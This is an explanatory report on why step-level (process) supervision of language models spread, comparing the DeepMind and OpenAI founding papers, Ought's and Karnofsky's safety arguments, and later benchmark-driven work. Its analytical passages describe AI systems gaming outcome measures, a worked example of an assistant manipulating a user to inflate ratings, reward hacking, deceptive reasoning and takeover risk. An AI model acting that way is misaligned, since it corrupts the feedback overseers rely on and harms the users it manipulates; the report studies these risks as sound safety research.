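# Did step-level supervision spread because of its safety case or its benchmark gains? Reading motives and influence from the papers

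## What is step-level supervision, and what is being asked about its uptake?

Step-level supervision is a way of training language models that gives feedback on each step of a model's written reasoning. Most technical papers call it process supervision. The alternative, outcome supervision, gives feedback only on whether the final answer is right. Researchers developed the step-level method mainly on mathematics problems, where solutions divide naturally into lines that a reader can check one by one.

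Two papers launched the method in its present form, and later work on step-level rewards cites them more than any others. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared process and outcome supervision on grade-school problems. Six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) repeated the comparison with a stronger model, far more human labels and harder problems. Both teams gave a safety reason and a performance reason for the method. A large literature followed, and it is not obvious which reason drove it.

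### How the method works

A language model usually does better on a hard question if it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought, or a reasoning trace. A trainer can grade the steps as well as the answer. One option is to have the model imitate solutions that people wrote line by line. Another is to build a reward model, a second model that reads an output and returns a score. The trainer can use the scores for reinforcement learning, which adjusts the first model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely, or can generate many outputs and keep the one with the highest score.

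An outcome reward model (ORM) learns to predict whether a whole solution reaches the right answer. A process reward model (PRM) learns to score each step. ORM labels cost almost nothing when a problem has an answer key, because a program can check the solution's answer against it. PRM labels are expensive because someone has to read the reasoning, a job done by people in both founding papers.

A solution that Uesato and colleagues printed shows the difference. The problem is to find how many face masks a man uses every two days if he changes his mask twice every time he goes out and goes out three times a day. The model's first step correctly multiplies 3 by 2 to get 6 masks a day. In the second step, the model writes that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", and then multiplies 6 by 2. The final line gives the right answer, 12.

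Outcome supervision compares 12 with the answer key and marks the solution correct. The garbled second step gets the same credit as the sound first one, and training on that label makes both more likely. In the DeepMind team's version of step-level supervision, an annotator looks for the first major mistake. Steps before it count as correct, and the rest count as incorrect, so the three lines of the mask solution get the labels correct, incorrect, incorrect. A trace error is a wrong step in a solution whose final answer is right, and the trace error rate is the share of right-answer solutions with at least one.

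To rank whole solutions, a PRM's step scores have to become one number. Lightman and colleagues used the probability that every step is correct, which they computed as a product:

solution score = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

where p₁ is the PRM's probability that the first step is correct, and T is the number of steps. Suppose a model writes three solutions to the mask problem and a PRM assigns the following probabilities, which are invented for illustration.

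| Solution | Step probabilities | Product | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound throughout | 0.98, 0.95, 0.97 | 0.90 | 12 (right) |
| Contains "2 days in a day" | 0.98, 0.15, 0.60 | 0.09 | 12 (right) |
| Adds 3 and 2 where it should multiply | 0.10, 0.80, 0.70 | 0.06 | 10 (wrong) |

Best-of-N selection means generating N solutions, scoring each and keeping the highest-scoring one. Here N is 3 and the PRM keeps the sound solution. An ORM's training labels would be the same for the top two rows, since both end in 12. The usual test of best-of-N selection checks only the chosen solution's final answer, so it would also have counted a success if the PRM had picked the garbled solution.

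Taking the product of the step scores marks down long solutions. Three steps at 0.95 each give 0.86, and ten give 0.60. Lightman's team noticed this bias and also tried scoring a solution by its weakest step, which made little difference (77.6% of problems solved, against 78.2% with the product).

The technical argument for step labels is that they make credit assignment easier, meaning that they help identify which step caused a failure. Outcome labels record only that a ten-line solution failed, so a model needs many such cases to learn what went wrong. On hard problems this is a poor signal, because most of the generated solutions contain an error. If 19 of every 20 attempts fail, the label "failed" carries about 0.07 bits of information. Locating the first mistake among ten equally likely steps adds about 3.3 bits. Lightman's team believed that easier credit assignment explained their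 results, and the results fit that explanation, but the team did not test it separately.

### The two founding results

Uesato and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Their most outcome-based system started from five worked examples and learned only from whether its answers were right. Their most step-based system imitated the human-written solutions that come with GSM8K. For most systems, they also used a reward model to choose among 96 generated solutions.

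| System | Trace error (%) | Final-answer error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from final answers, no reward model | 19.8 | 23.5 |
| Imitated human steps, no reward model | 11.4 | 22.3 |
| Learned from final answers, ORM chooses | 12.4 | 16.6 |
| Imitated human steps, ORM chooses | 4.4 | 14.8 |
| Imitated human steps, PRM chooses | 3.5 | 14.1 |
| Reinforcement learning against an ORM, without human steps | 5.5 | 13.8 |
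| Imitated human steps, then reinforcement learning against an ORM | 3.4 | 12.7 |
| Imitated human steps, then reinforcement learning against a PRM | 3.8 | 12.9 |

The two kinds of supervision gave similar results on final answers, though the outcome-based system needed one to four tokens (word fragments) of labelling per question, while imitation needed hundreds. Systems that learned directly from final answers made many more hidden mistakes in their reasoning (trace error), and using an outcome-supervised reward model (ORM) removed much of that difference.

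It is odd that an ORM helps with reasoning steps, since it was trained without step labels. The DeepMind team found that its judgements agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. They suspected that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally, and they warned that this might hold only for mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to correct answers. The paper concludes that low trace error required either step-level feedback or a reward model that emulates it.

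The abstract reports that trace error fell from 14.0% to 3.4% and final-answer error from 16.8% to 12.7%, but the two starting figures come from different earlier systems. The 14.0% is from PaLM, a Google model that got 25.6% of final answers wrong. The 16.8% is from a system built on OpenAI's Codex, for which the DeepMind team listed no trace error. The system that reached 3.4% and 12.7% combined imitation of human steps with an outcome-trained reward model and did not use the PRM.

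The trace figures are also uncertain. For each system, two people rated each of 200 correct-answer solutions, and they agreed on whether a whole trace was sound 87% of the time. Most traces were sound, so chance alone would produce much of that agreement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.34. The 3.4% is an average that becomes 0.0% if both raters must object to a step and 6.8% if one objection is enough. For the 12.4% in the table, the same two rules give 2.1% and 22.8%. The order of the systems is more reliable than the size of the gaps between them.

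Lightman and colleagues moved to MATH, a collection of competition problems, and used models derived from GPT-4. Apart from teaching the solution-writing model to write one step per line, they trained only the reward models. Human labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first mistake. The dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, and OpenAI released it. Because the team had used 4,500 of MATH's test problems for training, they evaluated on the remaining 500.

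The PRM picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the 500 problems when choosing from up to 1,860 solutions per problem, compared with 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for majority voting, which takes the most common answer. The PRM led at every number of solutions, and its lead grew as that number rose. On 234 questions from school-level science and mathematics exams that postdated the model's training data, the PRM scored 72.9% and the ORM 63.8%.

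The team pointed out that this was not a clean comparison. The ORM had about ten times as much training data, while the PRM's labellers had mostly seen wrong solutions chosen because an earlier PRM rated them highly. So the team ran a second experiment in which the large PRM replaced the human labellers and every small reward model learned from the same solutions. Step-level labels gave better results at every dataset size. This is stronger evidence for the method than the headline number, though the step labels came from a model.

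OpenAI found that step-level supervision improved final answers, while DeepMind had found almost no gain. Lightman's team at OpenAI attributed the difference to scale. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind had 9,856 step labels, roughly one-eightieth as many as OpenAI, and in the OpenAI data a small amount of step-level supervision did about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision.

The 2022 result is therefore mostly about hidden errors in reasoning, while the 2023 result is about final answers. The main measure in the 2023 paper would not detect an error in the steps. Researchers who only wanted a higher score had a weak reason to adopt step labels in November 2022 but a good one in May 2023. Models have since saturated both benchmarks. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, credit Gemini 1.5 Pro with the first GSM8K score above 90% and date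 near-perfect accuracy on MATH to December 2024. Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark* lists GPT-5 at 99.4% on a 500-problem MATH set credited to Lightman's team.

### What the question is

Uptake means later researchers using, extending or adapting the method, and there has been plenty of it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, traces step rewards to mathematical reasoning, cites both founding papers, and then covers variants for other domains and for computer code. Asking why the method spread raises at least three separate questions about this literature.

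This report asks three questions. The first is why nineteen authors at two companies did the founding work, and why their managers paid for the labelling. The second is why others adopted the method. They were a much larger and more scattered group, and most had no part in the founders' decisions. The third is whether the safety framing had any counterfactual influence, meaning whether things would have gone differently if the same method, numbers and dataset had appeared without the safety argument.

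The founders and adopters of step-level supervision may have had different motives. If the founders cared mostly about safety and the adopters mostly about benchmark scores, the safety argument might have made no difference, since the adopters would have used the method for its gains anyway. Or it might have mattered a great deal earlier, if it helped to justify paying people for 800,000 labels that others, who may never have read it, later used to raise their scores.

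For the uptake itself, four answers are in play, and different research groups may fit different ones.

The safety explanation is that researchers adopted step-level supervision because they wanted reasoning that people can check and endorse, and that better scores were welcome but not decisive. If so, we would expect some groups to accept lower accuracy in exchange for fewer hidden errors.

The benchmark-led answer is that researchers adopted step-level supervision because it helped models solve more problems. On this view, the safety argument was background and did not affect adoption, so a method with the same gains and no safety argument would have spread just as far.

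Step-level supervision may also have spread because of its benchmark gains while keeping the property that made it safer. The safety benefit would then have spread even if no adopter wanted it. OpenAI's researchers hoped for this. Safer methods sometimes perform worse, and the lost performance, called the alignment tax, discourages people from using them. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), the announcement that accompanied the paper, reported a negative tax in mathematics and said that this "could increase the adoption of process supervision". Evidence about motives cannot distinguish this answer from the benchmark-led one, because the adopters' motives are the same in both. The difference is whether the adopted versions still reward reasoning that humans have judged, or only steps that a program predicts will lead to the right answer.

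The remaining answer is that researchers arrived at the idea independently. Credit assignment is an old problem, and people working on it had reasons to grade intermediate steps whether or not anyone at DeepMind or OpenAI published. Li, Lin and colleagues (2023) released a preprint of *Making Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier* in June 2022, five months before the DeepMind paper. Their step labels came from a program that matched intermediate numerical results, without human judgement. When Uesato and colleagues tried that approach on GSM8K, they got 15.9% final-answer error, against 14.1% with their own human-labelled PRM. In 2015, researchers had already trained neural networks to imitate every step of a computer program's execution. If independent arrival explains most of the uptake, many researchers cited the founding papers by convention, for an idea they would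 have reached anyway.

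## What purposes did the founding papers state?

The safety argument for supervising steps predates both founding papers. Stuhlmüller and Byun made it in April 2022 in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a post about the priorities of their organisation, Ought, which was building an AI research assistant called Elicit. They placed machine-learning systems on a spectrum. At one end, people divide a task into parts they understand and supervise the reasoning in each part. At the other, developers optimise the whole system against a measure of its final results.

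Their near-term reason for preferring process was usefulness. Nobody can quickly collect results for a thirty-year forecast, a policy decision or a piece of theoretical research, so systems that learn only from results will improve fastest at tasks with quick feedback, such as keeping people watching videos. Supervising the reasoning would let developers apply machine learning to tasks with slow feedback too.

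The long-term reason for supervising steps was that capable systems would game their outcome measures. These measures only approximate what people want, and a strong optimiser may find it easier to corrupt them than to do the work. Stuhlmüller and Byun mentioned compromised sensors and corrupted institutions, and said AI takeover could result.

Ought had a capability motive from the start, which was to improve performance on tasks that have no answer key. The mathematics problems on which DeepMind and OpenAI later tested the method all have one. On benchmarks, the two authors expected process supervision to be at a disadvantage. They wrote that end-to-end training could almost always do better on any single metric, and that DeepMind and OpenAI had better infrastructure for outcome-based training and a "research aesthetic" that favoured it. But they thought impressive results from process-based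 feedback might change research tastes, an early version of the forecast OpenAI made a year later. One commenter on the post doubted that the change would last, because anyone running a process-based system would face strong pressure to optimise it for the outcome metric.

DeepMind's paper is not independent of this post. Stuhlmüller and Byun said they had almost no new ideas, and credited any they did have mainly to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and to Jonathan Uesato. Uesato gave feedback on their draft and, seven months later, was first author of the DeepMind paper, which cites the post as a source of its framing.

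### Where each motive appears

| Part of the document | Uesato and colleagues, November 2022 | Lightman and colleagues, May 2023 | OpenAI's announcement, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract or first paragraph | Hidden reasoning errors, with education as the example | Reliable models, the MATH score, the cost of human feedback | The MATH score, then an "important alignment benefit" |
| Introduction | Education first, then detecting deception and manipulation | Logical errors; one sentence on alignment advantages and one on "misaligned behavior" | Fewer hallucinations as a step towards aligned AGI |
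| Main measure | Final-answer error and trace error, the second for a safety reason | Final answers only | Final answers only |
| Discussion | Human understanding, then tampering with feedback | Credit assignment, then a subsection on alignment | Alignment, placed before the results |
| Ending | Error rates and generalisation to other domains | Hope that the data will advance alignment research | A method that may be both "more performant and more aligned" |

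The DeepMind team discussed safety in the body of their paper but not in the abstract or conclusion. In the introduction, they argued that reasoning that people can follow may, in the longer term, help catch systems that use deceptive or unethical means to get superficially good results. They acknowledged that the limited scope of their dataset "prevents studying certain safety problems".

Uesato and colleagues' choice of measure is better evidence of a motive than any of these passages. They reported trace error separately because, "from a safety perspective", they cared most about errors that an easy check, such as comparing final answers, would miss. Measuring trace error took 4,000 readings across ten systems, with each solution rated twice, whereas final-answer error needs only a string comparison. A team that cared only about its GSM8K score would have had no reason to collect these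 ratings.

The discussion contains a longer safety argument, which the team listed among motivations "yet to be empirically validated". It concerns tampering, where a system corrupts the feedback it learns from. Their example is an assistant that talks repeatedly with a user. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are ten conversations and that frank replies earn a rating of 6 every time, for a total of 60. A manipulative first reply earns only 5 but makes the user easier to please, so the nine later ratings are each 9, for a total of 86. Training on total satisfaction therefore favours manipulation. If an evaluator instead scores each reply on its own merits, the later ratings do not count towards the first reply, and the frank reply scores higher, at 6 to 5.

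None of this could happen in GSM8K, which has no user to influence. Uesato and colleagues expected the two kinds of feedback to agree more closely in mathematics than in other domains. They also recommended outcome feedback wherever a reliable and complete evaluation metric exists, which favours outcome feedback for final answers on GSM8K. They chose the dataset because it was a competitive benchmark that came with written reasoning, so they could make the comparison without collecting solutions themselves.

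OpenAI's paper puts performance before alignment. In the introduction, Lightman and colleagues list more precise feedback as the first reason to favour process supervision and alignment as the second. They later explain their results in terms of credit assignment, then discuss alignment in the subsection that follows. There they argue that process supervision is more likely to produce interpretable reasoning, and that it is "inherently safer" because it rewards good reasoning directly instead of using outcomes as a proxy. They cite Ought's post for the safety claim. The abstract says the dataset was released "to support related research", and only the conclusion specifies research on the alignment of language models.

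The announcement that OpenAI published with the paper reverses the emphasis. Both texts open with language models that make logical mistakes, but "Let's Verify Step by Step" calls reducing hallucinations "essential to improve reasoning capabilities", while the announcement calls it "a critical step towards building aligned AGI". The announcement's seven credited authors all wrote the paper too, so a difference in personnel does not explain the change. The likelier explanation is the audience, with benchmark results for machine-learning researchers and the company's larger purpose for everyone else. If so, the order of the motives mostly reflects what the writers expected readers to value and does not show which reason came first for them.

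The announcement also overstates what the team did. According to its first sentence, OpenAI trained a model by rewarding each correct step of reasoning. But Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not use reinforcement learning on the solution-writing model, so it was never rewarded for correct steps. The claim that process supervision encourages models to follow a process humans endorse is therefore about a later stage of training, which the paper leaves to future work.

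A little evidence comes from outside the documents. Lightman later said of the early days of MathGen, OpenAI's mathematical reasoning team, "We were trying to make the models better at mathematical reasoning". Gizbot's *OpenAI Wants to Develop AI That Understands You Without Being Told* repeats the remark from an interview with TechCrunch. Lightman was recalling the team's general work years afterwards, not discussing this paper, but the remark fits the order of reasons in the paper better than the order in the announcement.

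### The forecast of a negative alignment tax

In the paper's subsection on alignment, Lightman and colleagues also forecast that a negative alignment tax could lead more developers to adopt process supervision, which they believed would have "positive alignment side-effects". They did not know whether the results would hold outside mathematics, and OpenAI limited the forecast accordingly, claiming a negative tax "at least in the math domain".

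If every later paper gave benchmark scores as its only reason for using step-level supervision, that would match the forecast. It would not show that the founders' safety purpose was insincere or that it failed. Whether wider use also makes systems safer depends on what people adopted.

The 2023 paper's definition of the tax is a weak point because it covers only accuracy. The tax was positive in labelling work, since OpenAI's labellers produced 1,085,590 step labels, including those the team discarded, and the ORM needed no human labels. OpenAI's release of the data removed that work for anyone who could use MATH problems and solutions from its model. Everyone else had a reason to look for ways to get the accuracy without the human labour. Other sources of labels soon became common. According to *LeanPRM* (2026), a paper on verifying mathematical proofs, step labels now mostly come from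 human annotators or from the outcomes of sampled continuations. In the second method, a program has a model finish the solution from a given step many times and checks the answers.

That matters because the safety benefit in the 2023 argument comes from human endorsement. If the label for a step records only how often the step leads to the right answer, outcomes are the proxy again. The incentive that was forecast to spread the method also encourages removing people from it.

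Even with human labels, the safety case would depend on three other conditions. First, the step scores would have to train the model that writes the reasoning, since using them only to choose the best of many solutions leaves that model unchanged. Second, the written steps would have to be the reasoning that produces the answer. Uesato and colleagues warned that they may not be, since most of the computation happens inside the network, and thought this especially important in domains where a model might deceive. Third, people would have to keep understanding the steps. The DeepMind team gave the example of computer chip layout. A developer can optimise a layout against measured power consumption and area without a theory of good layouts, but judging each step would require detailed expertise. The team concluded that for process-based methods to compete in general, human understanding would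 have to improve, perhaps with help from AI.

### Doubts on LessWrong

Some readers on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, were sceptical of OpenAI's announcement. One, who had seen only an excerpt, wondered how much "alignment washing" was going on, meaning capability research presented as safety research, and asked what an unaligned chain of thought would look like in a mathematics problem. Another found the argument for a negative tax compelling but said the experiments were about improving capabilities and touched on safety only by analogy. A third professed shock that more effortful human feedback had given a better result.

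Lightman and colleagues describe reaching the right answer by incorrect reasoning as "misaligned behavior", and cite the DeepMind paper for evidence that process supervision reduces it. Under their labelling instructions, human endorsement meant that a step was correct, reasonable in context, easy to verify and a move towards the solution. Labellers were to mark a correct step negative if it relied on a calculation too hard to check. The labels therefore rewarded reasoning that was both correct and possible for people to follow, which is a modest version of the safety argument's goal.

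The second objection is mostly right. The 2023 team did not measure trace error, and they preferred to label wrong solutions, where trace errors cannot occur. Only 14.2% of the labelled solutions ended in the correct answer. In their smaller, controlled experiment, they treated right answers reached by wrong reasoning as a confounding factor that might unfairly hurt the ORM, and they thought MATH arguably over-emphasised the problem.

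That experiment nevertheless contains the best reply in the paper. The team trained two sets of small reward models on outcome labels for the same solutions. One set's labels came from checking the final answer, and the other's came from the large PRM's judgment of whether the whole solution was sound. The second set chose correct solutions noticeably more often. The team attributes this to the large PRM giving better supervision on solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. If that is right, the PRM had learned to detect trace errors from data that contained few of them, and detecting them was useful. The evidence is indirect, since the experiment still scored everything by final answers and nobody checked the explanation by reading the solutions.

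*Let's Verify Step by Step* acknowledges that step labels carry more information than outcome labels, and says that labeling stopped at the first mistake to limit this advantage. It also argues that step labels take little extra human effort where there is no answer key, because a person judging whether a solution is right has to look for its first mistake anyway. MATH has an answer key, so this argument does not apply there, but it would apply in the domains Ought cared about.

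### Different methods under the same name

Part of the confusion over whether this was safety research comes from the name "process-based", which people were using by 2023 for at least three methods with different safety arguments.

In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Karnofsky (2022) described a system that receives tasks of the form "produce a plan that looks good to humans" and is rewarded according to whether people approve of the plan when they read it, not how well it works. The purpose is to remove the incentive a system has, when rewarded for real results, to interfere with the world in ways nobody notices. If reward depends on approval of a plan, the only thing left to manipulate is the person reading it.

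Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (MONA is a later name for the same idea), explained how Karnofsky's version differs from Ought's proposal. Byrnes had first assumed that the idea was to restrict how much thinking a model could do out of sight, and learned otherwise in a 7,000-word comment thread with Karnofsky. In Karnofsky's version, the essential rule is that no training signal passes through the real-world consequences of the system's actions. The system thinks in a sealed environment and proposes a step. Occasionally a person audits the proposal before anyone carries it out, and the resulting update applies only to the thinking since the previous step. That thinking can be completely opaque. Byrnes's example is a system that brainstorms unobserved for five hours and then proposes sending an email.

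Byrnes thought that Ought's version probably did depend on restricting hidden processing, and the post supports this, since Ought wanted to limit both black-box computation and intermediate results that people cannot interpret. Karnofsky's aims were narrower. In *All of HoldenKarnofsky's Comments + Replies*, he said there was no assurance that the system would not reason dangerously, and hoped only that behaviour that training never reinforced might not appear.

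Step scoring in mathematics is a third thing. The differences are easiest to see by applying each definition to particular cases.

| Training arrangement | Process-based for Ought? | Process-based for Karnofsky? | Step-level supervision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model thinks unseen for hours, and a person grades its plan before anyone acts on it | No | Yes | No |
| A program marks a mathematics solution by its final answer alone | No | Yes, on Byrnes's account, as no real-world consequences intervene | No |
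| A grader scores each written step of an agent's work after seeing what the step led to in the world | No | No | Yes |

The second row is a problem for the founding papers. If process supervision is safe because it keeps real-world consequences out of the reward, an ORM trained on MATH is about as safe as a PRM, and comparing the two cannot test the idea. If it is safe because people understand each step, the comparison is relevant but the argument about tampering is not. Uesato and colleagues used both arguments. They came closest to Karnofsky's version in their reinforcement learning against a PRM, which treated each step as its own episode. The model wrote 96 candidates for the next step, the system kept the one with the highest PRM score, and the process repeated from there.

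The alignment tax may also differ between these methods. Byrnes accepted that the tax on Karnofsky's version might be zero or negative for the systems of 2023, but expected it to become extremely high for much more capable ones. One reason is that an auditor lacks context. Suppose a system designing an aeroplane proposes emailing the bolt supplier to ask what temperature was used to temper the steel. An auditor can hardly tell whether the idea is excellent or pointless without redoing much of the design work, yet training requires the auditor to prefer it to thousands of similar proposals that would not advance the project. OpenAI's labellers had no such problem because they could see the question, the earlier steps and the correct answer. A negative tax in competition mathematics is therefore weak evidence about the tax on auditing long projects. Byrnes based his estimate on a future system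 built around reinforcement learning in a way that resembles the human brain, and warned that it might not apply to language models.

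## What reasons do later papers give for using step-level rewards?

Most researchers who took up step-level supervision had no part in the founding papers, so the most direct evidence of their reasons is what they wrote. They usually explain why their problem matters in the abstract and introduction, and some add an impact statement, a short passage on the work's effects outside the field. Social scientists would code these passages by listing the possible reasons in advance, writing a rule for identifying each, and applying the rules sentence by sentence. This is more reliable than skimming, because a reader who expects a safety motive can find one wherever the word "alignment" appears.

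### A template from machine learning as a whole

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) studied the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Six annotators read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper, over 3,500 sentences in all, and marked every property that a sentence treated as desirable. They began with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier literature, added other values as they found them, and ended with 59. They also graded how well each paper connected its project to a need in society, and noted whether it discussed possible harm.

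Performance was the most common value, in 96% of the papers, followed by generalisation (89%), building on past work (88%), quantitative evidence (85%), efficiency (84%) and novelty (77%). No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. In justifying their projects, 68% of the papers mentioned no need in society, 17% named one without explaining the connection, 11% gave some explanation and 4% argued the point rigorously. No possible harm was mentioned in 98% of the papers. Papers that mentioned a real-world use mostly did so in the introduction and seldom returned to it.

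Two people annotated each paper in a 40% subset to test agreement. The pairs agreed 87.0% of the time on which values appeared, but kappa was only 0.45. Kappa was higher for the two graded questions, at 0.60 and 0.79. Birhane's (2021) doctoral thesis, *Automating Ambiguity*, reports an earlier version of the study with 67 values and a Cohen's kappa of 0.61. A new study should plan around the lower, later figure. If trained readers agree only moderately on dozens of values, a study of motives should use a few broad codes with explicit rules.

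Birhane's team also noted that authors write conference papers to win over reviewers. The values in a paper are therefore the ones its authors think the community wants to hear. An accuracy reason in a paper on step-level rewards is weak evidence about its authors, since nearly everyone gives one. Silence about safety is weak evidence too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of safety-minded groups mention safety in print and one in twenty of the other groups do. A mention then multiplies the odds that a group is safety-minded by ten, while silence only cuts them roughly in half (0.50 / 0.95 = 0.53).

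Identifying the values in papers by hand is slow, and Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) tried to automate it in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*. They labelled 1,032 sentences for ten values, built classifiers from word lists, and ran them on 226,600 abstracts published between 2013 and 2022. On held-out test sentences, the classifiers' F1 scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.88. (F1 combines the share of flagged sentences that express the value with the share of sentences expressing the value that are flagged, and 1 is perfect.) The word lists beat a language model prompted with examples on at least five of the ten values. In AI-related subfields, seven values became more common in abstracts over the decade.

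This tool would not answer the question. Its ten values do not include safety or human oversight. The closest are "Fairness, Bias, Privacy & Ethics" and "Societal Implications". The abstracts end in 2022, before the later papers begin. Coding abstracts alone would also misclassify one of the founding papers, because DeepMind's team left their safety argument out of the abstract.

A new word list for safety could fill the gap, but rare motives are hard to count automatically. If 20 of 1,000 papers gave a safety reason, a classifier that caught 16 of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the other 980 would flag 65 papers, and only about a quarter of those flags would be right. Birhane and colleagues tested automatic labelling on their own sample and found that keyword searches and simple classifiers skewed the results towards values that are easy to spot. A program could screen thousands of papers,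 but someone would have to read the ones it flagged.

### Six codes, and a rule for "alignment"

The following codes cover the reasons that recur in papers on step-level rewards.

| Code | Apply it when the authors say that step-level rewards |
|---|---|
| Test accuracy | help a model solve more problems or score higher on a benchmark |
| Credit assignment or sparse reward | show training which step helped or failed, or give a signal where final answers give none |
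| Cheaper labels | can come from a process that costs less money or human effort |
| Search at answer time | help choose among candidate solutions, or steer them, while the model is answering |
| Interpretability or trust | make reasoning easier for people to follow, or expose wrong steps behind right answers |
| Safety or oversight | prevent or reveal harmful, deceptive or uncontrolled behaviour, or keep people able to judge what a system does |

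A paper can receive several codes. For each one, the coder should also record where the reason appears and whether the paper includes any measurements relevant to it.

The safety code is the hardest to apply, because many authors use "alignment" for fitting a model to any target. *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (2024), a survey, says that a verifier which marks mathematics answers right or wrong lets models "achieve automated alignment on these objective tasks". Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, write of "aligning language models with target reasoning behaviors", by which they mean better grade-school mathematics. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, describe the field as moving towards "reasoning alignment". *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM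 Reasoning* (2025) says more explicitly that reward models for reasoning check whether the reasoning is correct and leave aside broader criteria such as helpfulness and safety.

A workable rule is to code a passage as safety if it meets two conditions. It has to mention something worse than a wrong answer, such as deception, manipulation, harmful output or people losing the ability to check a system, and it has to claim that supervising steps helps prevent or reveal that problem. A quick test is to replace "alignment" with "performance on the task". If the sentence still means the same thing, it should not be coded as safety.

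Ahmadi's phrase keeps its meaning after the replacement, so it gets only the accuracy code. The alignment benefit in OpenAI's 2023 announcement does not, because that benefit was that the model follows reasoning people endorse, whatever its score. Other cases are harder to code. Lightman and colleagues called a right answer from wrong reasoning "misaligned behavior". They were not describing a loss of accuracy, but they named no harm either, so that sentence belongs under interpretability or trust. Their paper gets the safety code for its separate argument that outcomes are only a proxy for good reasoning, and a strict coder might dispute even that.

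The term "reward hacking" needs the same care. It means raising the score that a reward model or program gives without doing what the designers wanted. Some authors object to it on performance grounds, because it wastes training and lowers accuracy, and others on safety grounds, because a system may learn to act in ways its overseers cannot detect.

### Higher scores and cheaper labels

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), at Peking University, DeepSeek and other institutions, published *MATH-SHEPHERD* seven months after OpenAI's paper. They praised PRMs for "identifying the specific location of any errors", which is a credit-assignment reason. They objected that the human annotation OpenAI relied on is "quite costly" for difficult reasoning, which holds back both research and practical use. They replaced the annotators with a program that judges a step by whether a model can still reach the right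 answer from it.

The evidence in Math-Shepherd is all about accuracy. Reinforcement learning with its automatic step scores raised the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. The same training with an outcome reward model (ORM), which scores only the final answer, reached 81.8% and 31.3%, so step scores account for about two points of each gain. The paper also reports that its labels beat OpenAI's human labels on MATH, and credits this to having four times as much data, drawn from models like the ones it tested.

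Wang's team wrote that PRMs resemble people, who expect a solution with a faulty step to end badly, "mirroring the way human judgment works". This is an argument about accuracy rather than human oversight, since the claim is that a wrong step predicts a wrong answer. The DeepMind team had considered trace errors the most important errors for safety in 2022, but a year later Wang's team treated them as noise in the training data. They acknowledged that outcome labels misgrade solutions containing such errors, and replied that an ORM trained on those labels still works.

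The emphasis also changed at Google DeepMind. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a labelling method called OmegaPRM. Its twelve authors worked at Google and Google DeepMind, and none had worked on the 2022 paper. They complained that existing ways of labelling steps were "prohibitively expensive to scale", and that intermediate results in long solutions get neither reward nor penalty. They mentioned alignment as a goal only when discussing reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they credited with aligning models with human preferences and so "significantly enhancing model capabilities".

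Luo's team advertised their method as working "without any human intervention or supervision". They presented it as an advantage to remove the human judgement on which the founders' safety case rested. They did include a limitation headed "Human supervision is still necessary", but by this they meant that the method needs problems with an answer key.

Both groups used cheaper labels to get more of them. Luo's team reported 15 million labels for the computing budget that gave an older automatic method 200,000, and they trained on 1.5 million. Birhane and colleagues found a similar pattern in their sample, where 84% of papers valued efficiency but only 15% of those valued needing few resources. "Cheaper labels" is therefore rarely a complete reason, and a coder should also ask what the extra labels were for. In both of these papers, the purpose was a higher score.

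Luo's team reported that their method took a Gemini Pro model from 51% to 69.4% on the 500-problem MATH set, but plain majority voting achieved most of that gain. Voting over 64 solutions reached 67.2%, and weighting the votes with a PRM trained on OpenAI's human labels reached 67.6%. The new labels added 2.2 points over voting and 1.8 over the PRM trained on human labels.

The abstract of *Rewarding Progress* (2024) focuses on credit assignment and search. It proposes rewarding each step for progress, meaning the change in the chance of a correct final answer. For example, a step that raises the chance from 40% to 55% (invented numbers) earns 0.15. The chance has to be measured with a different model than the one being trained. Using these rewards to guide search at answer time was more than 8% more accurate and 1.5 to 5 times more compute-efficient than using ORMs. The abstract gives no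 safety reason, though DeepMind's 2022 paper shows that an abstract alone can't settle whether there was one.

Sparse reward is the main complaint in *VeriGate* by Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) at the University of Maryland. They started from GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning for reasoning models. For each problem, the model writes a group of solutions and a program checks the final answers, scoring each 1 or 0. The training signal for a solution is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's spread:

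signal for solution i = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

If every solution in the group is wrong, every score equals the average and the signal is zero. Agrawal's team used groups of eight. All eight attempts fail about 0.4% of the time when a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem, but about 66% of the time when it has a 5% chance, so it usually learns nothing from the hardest problems. Among the MATH training problems, 45.6% gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model no reward, and one full pass of training reduced this only to 39.9%.

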